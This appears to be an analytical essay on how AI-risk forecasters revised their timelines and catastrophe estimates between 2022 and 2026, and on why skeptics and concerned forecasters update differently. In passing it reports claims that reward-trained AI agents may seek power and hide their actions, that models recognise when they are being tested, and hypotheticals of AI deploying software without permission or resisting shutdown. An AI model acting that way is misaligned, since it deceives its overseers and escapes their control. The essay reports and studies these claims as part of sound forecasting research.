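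A reader commenting in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suggests that social pressure might have kept Carlsmith's original figure low, and notes that Carlsmith and Cotra both later revised their forecasts in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra attributed her revision largely to further thought and discussion. The commenter was describing motivated reasoning, not dishonesty, and offers no direct evidence about Carlsmith. If the suggestion is right, a forecaster's estimate can rise because a higher number has become more respectable to state publicly.

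In September 2026, Christiano argued that full automation of AI research might be anywhere from several months to several years away, and that six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, and he thought this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. Christiano had taken this argument seriously for years, and he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that such behavior had "long seemed theoretically possible", but that recent incidents suggested it was more than that.

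He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would give about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so he expected the yearly risk to rise. He said the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise or stable model. He wrote that most people "could" die after a loss of control, not that they would, so his numbers aren't estimates of AI catastrophe in the XPT's sense.

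In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he based his view partly on hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced within about a month and on METR's findings about Anthropic. If he meant 10%, his estimate had risen from 4% to 10% in two months. But 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio, since 10% is two and a half times 4% and 4% is four times 1%, so the remark might reflect a smaller change than the headline implies. He also said that the risk would be well above 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions, so his estimate depended on what he assumed they would do.

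Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nothing slowed development. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

Kokotajlo, an argument-driven forecaster, changed his view of the danger less than his timelines. When a reader of the January 2026 post asked about his probability of doom, he replied that he didn't track it closely. He said that since 2022 governance had gone worse than he expected and technical safety work had gone better, and that he usually thought of the two as roughly cancelling out. By his own rough account, then, his view of the risk had held steady until early 2026.

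### Sentinel and Samotsvety

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel moved its forecast for superintelligence from 2031 to about 2028. The 2031 figure was the median of five forecasters' medians, which Sentinel listed in reply to a reader as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The question was conditional on no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown happening first.

If the same five people answered again and Sentinel combined their answers in the same way, the median could fall to 2028 even if the two most skeptical members kept their estimates. The other three would only have to move theirs two or three years earlier. So the group's new date doesn't show that a forecaster who had expected superintelligence in 2050 found the new evidence convincing.

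Sentinel's members may also differ from the superforecasters in the XPT. In an earlier forecast, 11 members of Samotsvety, which Lifland helped to found, put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrived by 2070. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. The five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group gave 23%, still far above the 1% that XPT superforecasters gave for extinction on a similar assumption, although existential catastrophe covers more than extinction.

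Samotsvety's members had good forecasting records, and many of them thought AI was very dangerous, so skilled forecasters evidently don't always give low estimates. For the same reason, Sentinel's shift towards earlier dates is weak evidence about whether people who distrust arguments for AI risk have changed their minds.

### Skeptics

Narayanan and Kapoor changed their emphasis more than their main claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its economic and social effects to take decades. Electricity, for instance, made factories much more productive only after they adopted new layouts and working practices. They used "normal" to include technologies that transform the economy, as electricity did.

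In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, but did not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still argued that changes in people and organisations would determine how quickly AI had its effects. They also saw a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended tasks.

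The widening gap explains how they could accept the year's mathematical results without adopting the AI Futures Project's conclusions. A machine-checked proof shows that AI can solve a problem when a computer can verify the answer, but running a research programme or a government department involves many judgements that nobody can check quickly. Their position would be weaker if AI began to do such work well and organisations adopted it immediately. They reject numerical estimates of existential risk, so we can't tell whether they have become more worried about it.

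An OpenAI researcher with over 15 years in the field changed position more clearly. He had reasoned from base rates, expecting language models to follow earlier AI methods, many of which seemed mysterious at first and later became ordinary, limited tools. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he writes that he no longer thinks the models' limitations, such as their need for so much data, reduce the danger much. He is especially concerned that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, which makes their good behaviour in tests less informative.

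Although he gives no probability, his case fits the disposition hypothesis more closely than any other individual's, because he gave what he saw language models do more weight than a historical pattern. But he had always believed that some computer programs could lead humanity to a bad or nonexistent future, so he already accepted the abstract argument and changed his mind about whether it applied to language models.

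Skeptics whose estimates have not changed are harder to document, because people rarely publish a post to say so. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* sets out the outside view. It points out that past predictions of imminent AGI failed, that investors do not seem to expect AGI within five years, and that most experts and superforecasters put it nearer 50 or 100 years away than five or ten. It also argues that AGI would need scientific breakthroughs that could take decades. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* rates AGI by that date as less likely than Jill Stein of the Green Party winning the US presidency was in 2024, partly because about three-quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI.

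Each post records a view at one date, so neither shows that its author kept that view through 2026. Some of the reasons they give have also weakened. By spring 2026 the LEAP superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047, about 21 years away, so someone who deferred to superforecasters should have changed their estimate too. A skeptic who relies mostly on the record of failed predictions has less reason to change theirs until AGI arrives.

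### Which changes reach the public

People who change their minds attract attention. The headline of Croxton's article is a confession of error, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) covered Christiano's September statement the morning after he published it. If ten of 100 forecasters bring their dates forward by five years and the other 90 don't change theirs, the average moves by six months, but a reader who hears only from the ten will think that forecasters moved by five years.

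The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem because it planned to update its forecasts every quarter, whatever had happened. Its August update reported that the dates had barely changed. The November update came out early because of METR's report, so it is more like the dramatic changes that reach the news.

Newspapers also report changes towards later dates. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. But 2027 had been the single most likely year in their forecast. The median was later, because the forecast gave some weight to much later dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years since the scenario's publication. He and Lifland complained that several newspapers had made the same comparison,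 and that some had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. They wrote to each publication's contact address, and the only one that replied denied making any error.

Published dates can also change because of new definitions or corrected errors. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and its forecasters had made different assumptions. They then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. That decision alone would make the date earlier for anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown. Sentinel first published its median as 2039 and later corrected it to 2031, so a reader who compared the wrong figure with 2028 would see a change of 11 years instead of three.

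Casual remarks can look like changes of mind too. Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In one, he called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments. In the other, from April 2024, he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Only the first estimate has a deadline and was meant for governments, so the difference between them can't measure how much his view changed.

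The forecasters also influence one another. In August, Kokotajlo used a slower growth rate than he thought the survey data suggested, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. In November, Christiano and the AI Futures Project cited the same METR report. Shifts in the same direction by several well-known forecasters within a month are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

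## What the movement says about trust in abstract argument

Since 2022, forecasters have changed their timelines much more clearly than their estimates of catastrophe. The disposition hypothesis would explain why superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts did, but several other explanations also fit that result. These explanations differ most in their predictions about estimates of catastrophe, where the data are poorest.

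### Five explanations

If the disposition hypothesis is right, skeptics distrust theory on any subject, so a working system can persuade them where an argument did not.

Skeptics might instead start from different beliefs about how fast the world changes. Someone who expects slow change can trust careful argument as much as anyone and still doubt that so much will happen before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. One side thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that some people may also think the world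 is more fragile than others do, which would explain why XPT participants who worried about AI also tended to worry about pandemics and nuclear war.

Another possible explanation is the kind of evidence language models have provided, which is much more about what AI can do than about whether it will cause a catastrophe. People surprised by the models would then have reason to change their timelines but little reason to change their view of the danger. The superforecasters McCaslin and colleagues consulted fit this explanation, since they expected to learn far more from AI-caused deaths than from the arrival of human-level AI.

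Forecasters may also follow people they trust, out of loyalty or because they share sources of information. Finally, Karger and colleagues propose that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially about events too distant for anyone to prove them wrong.

| Explanation | Timelines | Catastrophe estimates | Argument-driven forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different trust in argument | Base-rate reasoners move most | Base-rate reasoners' estimates rise as real systems confirm the theory | Hold nearly steady |
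| Different beliefs about the speed of change | Base-rate reasoners move once change is visibly fast | Rise somewhat, as harm becomes possible sooner | Move when progress is faster or slower than they expected |
| Evidence about capability, not harm | Everyone moves in proportion to their surprise | Hardly change in either group | Change timelines more than risk estimates |
| Loyalty and shared information | Members of a group move together | Change when trusted peers change theirs | Hold steady while their peers do |
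| Search for confirming evidence | Converge where results will soon settle the question | Stay apart, or move further apart | Hold steady whatever happens |

Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner without becoming more worried about an extremely bad outcome. New evidence about capability could explain this without any difference in how people reason. The superforecasters' larger move on AI's impact in 2025 and 2026 is less useful for choosing between the explanations, because they had more to correct and most of the explanations predict a larger move.

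The disposition hypothesis also fits poorly with what the skeptics of 2023 argued, because much of it was theory. Some reasoned that an AI could have an enormous range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Others argued that deception and violence have drawbacks, so an AI would often have easier ways to get what it wanted. One suggested that advanced AIs would try to stop anyone from building deadlier ones. Nobody had observed any of this in a superhuman AI. These skeptics may have rejected particular steps in the case for danger without distrusting abstract argument in general.

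*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the differences between the two camps by whether they concern definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. Two people who trust abstract argument equally can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about one causal premise, such as whether training an AI to succeed at tasks also makes it seek power.

### Why a steady estimate is ambiguous

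A forecaster's estimate can hold steady because they expected the news or because they ignored it. To tell these apart, one has to know what they would have done if the news had been different. As with the cruxes, a person's possible later estimates must average out to today's. For a catastrophe *H* and an event *E*, that means:

P(*H*) = P(*H*|*E*)P(*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*)P(not *E*)

Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They give an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most software engineering by a certain date, and they would raise their estimate to 21% if that happened. The rule then determines what their estimate must be if it doesn't happen:

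20% = (0.80 × 21%) + (0.20 × *x*), so *x* = 16%

The possible fall is four times as large as the possible rise because the forecaster thought the event four times as likely to happen as not.

A skeptic might put the risk at 2%, give the same event only a 20% chance, and go to 4% if it happened. This skeptic would need to fall only to 1.5% if it didn't. If the event happens, the skeptic's estimate doubles and the concerned forecaster's barely changes, although both have followed the same rule. They can move by different amounts because they had different expectations about AI progress, even if they trust argument equally.

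Keeping an estimate at about 20% is therefore reasonable only for a forecaster who would have lowered it if progress had stalled. A forecaster who would have stayed at 20% either way must have thought the progress irrelevant to the risk, and can't later cite it as confirmation. A third forecaster would have found a reason to stay at 20% whatever happened. All three report about 20% after the progress occurs.

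### What concerned forecasters committed themselves to

Some concerned forecasters said in advance what would lower their estimates. One question in the 2023 project was whether worldwide corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or less by 2030. The concerned participants' median probability for this was 12%. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe would be 10% if it happened and 25.8% if it didn't. These figures imply an overall estimate of about 24%, so learning that investment had not collapsed should have added only about two percentage points. A concerned forecaster who barely changed their estimate during the AI boom was therefore roughly consistent with these answers.

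These answers are only a weak commitment, though. On whether AI would reliably write long, bug-free programs by 2030, the concerned group's medians imply an overall estimate of about 22%, which success would raise by about three points and failure would lower by about six. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the estimate for failure themselves, and no participant had to review and accept it. They also discarded 13 of the conditional forecasts, about 2%, because they were logically incoherent.

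The calculation also depends on how participants understood the question. Asked "What is the risk if the government passes these AI laws?", they might have considered only the effect of the laws, which might make AI safer. Or they might have included what they would learn from the laws passing, perhaps that AI had become alarming enough to force the government to act. The averaging rule applies only if people take into account everything they would learn from the event. Based on the participants' written reasons, Rosenberg and colleagues believe most did.

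AI's solution of a famous open problem in mathematics should have made the concerned group slightly less worried, according to the group's medians. But in November 2026, Christiano gave AI's mathematical results as one reason for his higher estimate of the risk. He may never have agreed with the 2023 group on this point. Still, unless people commit beforehand to how a result would change their estimates, they can fit it to either conclusion.

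In 2025, the argument-driven forecasters Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both pushed back their AI timelines in response to disappointing progress. Neither has published a comparable series of catastrophe estimates, so it is unclear whether slower progress also made them less worried.

Two other questions from 2023 will provide a test by 2030. Everyone in the concerned group would become more worried if an AI wrote better AI-building software and deployed it without permission, or if an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model car from instructions. By the averaging rule, they should all become less worried if either deadline passes without the event, but only slightly, because the group's median probabilities were 10% for the software and 20% for the robot.

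### The burden of proof

People who expect an AI catastrophe may rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project pointed out that nobody has built AGI, that no weapon that could kill more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and that no supply chain has been automatic enough to run without people. A skeptic can simply point to this record, but a concerned forecaster has to explain in several steps why the future will be different. The long argument would then result from the position, regardless of the person's general habits of thought.

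If this is right, the two sides should swap methods when the record favours the other side, and to some extent they did in 2023. AI had been improving quickly, so concerned participants extrapolated the trends in computing power and model performance. Skeptics who expected progress to slow had to give theoretical reasons, for example that AI would run out of useful training data or that more capable systems would need a conceptual breakthrough. Their use of theory is hard to explain if the skeptics distrusted it on every subject.

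Another reader accepted the explanation but thought it did little to help the concerned side. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, this reader wrote, and a position doesn't become more likely because it is hard to defend. The reader compared them to the many arguments in academic philosophy that have plausible premises but convince almost nobody except their inventors. The reader also suspected that the incentives were unequal. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

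The same reader took the skeptics' refusal to move as an "extremely strong signal" that the argument was inadequate. The strength of that signal depends on how well superforecasters recognise a real danger. Suppose they would remain unpersuaded 90% of the time if no catastrophe were coming and 50% if one were. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, or odds of 0.25, would multiply those odds by 0.5/0.9 on learning that superforecasters remain unpersuaded. This gives odds of about 0.14, or a probability of 12%. The estimate would fall to 1% only if superforecasters missed a real danger less than 4% of the time. Their record covers questions that mostly resolve within a year or two, so nobody knows whether they are that reliable about the rest of the century.

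A modest rise in the superforecasters' estimates could matter a great deal to people who rely on their judgement. If the estimates had all risen to between 1% and 2%, these readers would have drawn a quite different lesson, even though the estimates would still have been far below the concerned group's.

### Whose change of mind counts

The 2023 participants relied heavily on the judgement of people like themselves. For each side, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. One side's question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put existential risk from AI at 5% or more. The other side's was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimate had halved.

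| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

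Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimate at all. One said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they couldn't persuade this skeptic now, they might not do so by changing their minds later. The concerned participants were somewhat more open to the other side. They would also become more worried if the five researchers kept their current views, because that would rule out a reassuring change of mind.

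This question would therefore probably increase the disagreement. In the median pair, the concerned participant was at 30% and the skeptic at one in a billion. The concerned participant would move to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't. The skeptic would not move in either case, and both participants thought a halving was unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish between following peers out of deference to the group (normative influence) and following them because a trusted person's change of mind suggests that person has learned something important (informational influence). The researchers think informational influence is more likely here, but they couldn't separate the two. An experiment might separate them by telling all the forecasters that their peers had changed their minds, but telling only some that those peers would see their answers.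 Forecasters who care about fitting in should move further toward their peers' view when their peers will see their answers.

They also argue that the disagreement can't be only about facts. If it were, each side would treat the other's change of mind as a sign of new facts and respond to it. Instead, each side mostly discounts the other's reasoning. That fits the disposition hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler account in which people trust those who already agree with them, regardless of how those people reason.

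Peer influence makes any later convergence harder to interpret. Suppose ten superforecasters raise their estimates after a worrying AI incident, and thirty more raise theirs because the first ten did. The median could jump even though only ten people judged the evidence for themselves. To detect this, the institute would need to know who had seen whose forecasts before answering.

### Searching for confirmation

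Karger and colleagues use their account to explain why four months of argument changed so few minds in the XPT. If participants had been weighing faint clues about the distant future as Bayes' rule requires, they should have learned something from one another. The lack of change is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence for their own side. Forecasters who are wrong about next year will soon be embarrassed, which gives them a reason to take unwelcome evidence seriously, but that reason is weak when the forecast is about 2100.

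The paper supports this with two findings. The participants most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk would be.

Both findings can be explained without a biased search for confirmation. Someone who thinks the danger will come from AI much more capable than today's has no reason to give extreme forecasts for the next few years. Participants who mostly talked to others worried about AI could have overestimated other people's worry by taking their friends' views as typical, which would be a mistake about the sample rather than about AI. The findings also concern only people who were very worried, so showing that both sides were searching for confirmation would require similar evidence about the skeptics.

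The account predicts that, since 2022, forecasts that can soon be checked should have become more alike, while those for 2100 should have remained far apart. The narrowing between superforecasters and experts on near-term benchmarks fits this prediction. But near-term questions have mostly been about capability and long-term ones about harm, so the same pattern would appear if the new evidence were irrelevant to harm. Questions about harm that resolve within a year or two would help distinguish these explanations. If the two groups' answers to those questions converged but their estimates for 2100 didn't, lack of feedback would be the more likely reason for the continued disagreement about 2100.

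People can also interpret the same words differently without any bias. A concerned forecaster who is asked to imagine that an AI has resisted being shut down may picture a system that defeats several governments, while a skeptic may picture a program that technically meets the definition and harms nobody. Rosenberg and colleagues note that these two people might report very different updates in advance but make the same update after seeing the same real incident. Hypothetical questions may therefore exaggerate the difference in how the two groups respond to evidence.

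### The missing test

To test the disposition hypothesis directly, researchers would have to measure, before the evidence arrives, how much people trust abstract argument on subjects unrelated to AI. They could give forecasters theoretical arguments and then real data about, say, epidemics, trade policy and new sources of energy, and record how much each changed their estimates. Those whose estimates changed a lot in response to data but little in response to arguments would score low on trust in argument. Some years later, the researchers would check whether low scorers had changed their AI estimates more than high scorers had.

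The comparison would have to use people who started with similar estimates of AI risk and similar expectations about AI progress. Otherwise low scorers might move more only because the new models surprised them more. It would also help to know whose opinions each person follows. Personality could confound the comparison too. The skeptics of 2023 spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so the institute suggested they might be more conscientious. People who spend longer on a survey may also revise their answers more thoroughly, regardless of how much they trust theory.

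The XPT, the 2023 project and the LEAP panel all lack such a measure. The Forecasting Research Institute lists part of the idea as future research, including whether trust in multi-step arguments carries over to other debates and whether it correlates with professional training or personality.

Two studies contain parts of the design. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered American studies, with 6,181 participants in total, to test whether political ideology predicts how far people revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Their work shows that researchers can study belief updating as behaviour instead of asking people how open-minded they are, but it tested the role of ideology rather than trust in theoretical argument.

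Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is closer in subject. Field designed it to find which arguments for AI safety persuade experts most, what their main objections are, and how well they know the theoretical research. Its respondents had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. However, how well someone knows an argument doesn't show how inclined they are to trust arguments in general. A survey confined to AI also can't show whether someone who rejects the case for AI risk would reject an equally long argument about something else.

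LEAP would be a practical place to run the test because its members already answer repeated questions. The institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters between 2025 and 2026. A sample of that size would have about a four in five chance of detecting a fairly weak correlation between trust in argument and later updates, about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. With only the panel's 60 superforecasters, the correlation would have to be about 0.35 for the same chance of detection. The measurement could predict how people react to the next few years of evidence, though it would come too late to explain how they reacted to ChatGPT.

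### Small changes and unreliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to both base rates and deduction applies to the estimates that all five explanations try to account for. Without either method, forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how accurate that is for events like extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on the resulting estimates.

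Karger replies to Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts. Policymakers who hold a hearing on AI risk assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and a published estimate at least lets people say where they disagree. He compares the work to the surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison only partly supports his case, because economists soon find out how wrong they were. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper that proposes reciprocal scoring for such questions, argues more modestly that better judgement would be valuable even if the gains were small and limited to planning one to five years ahead. That argument alone would give a government no reason to rely on an estimate for 2100.

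For some policies, the exact probability may not matter. Several of the 2023 skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. On this view, the two sides could support the same precautions despite their different estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 1% estimate is just as unreliable as the 25% one.

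Their objection is especially serious for small changes. The slight rise in the skeptics' median in 2023 could have come from one person, because the median of 11 people is a single person's answer. The rise was also only a fifth, while the skeptics' ten-minute and one-hour answers about dangerous abilities differed by a factor of four.

Larger groups can detect smaller changes. Suppose that random variation typically shifts each person's odds by a factor of about four between two occasions, even when their opinion hasn't changed. In log-odds, that is a standard deviation of about 1.4 for each answer and about 2 for the difference between two answers. The average change across 11 people then has a standard error of about 0.6, so only a rise of more than about threefold in the odds would stand out clearly from chance. With 60 superforecasters, the standard error is about 0.25, and a rise of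 about two-thirds would be enough. Random variation could therefore easily explain a move from 2% to 2.5% among the superforecasters, but would be an unlikely explanation for a move from 2% to 5%.

Asking the same people twice also removes some errors. If someone always writes 0.1% when they mean "almost impossible", the habit affects both answers and cancels out of the comparison. But averaging can't remove a shift that affects everyone at once, such as a growing sense that 5% is a respectable estimate of AI risk. Researchers could check for this by asking the same people about a danger that had been in the news very little, such as an asteroid strike. If their asteroid estimates also rose, at least part of the rise for AI would probably reflect a change in how people write down small probabilities.

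These comparisons may leave out the people most skeptical of abstract argument. Those who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI risk estimates may decline to join a forecasting panel or skip the question about catastrophe. Any matched panel would then lack some of the people whose reactions would be most useful for testing the disposition hypothesis.
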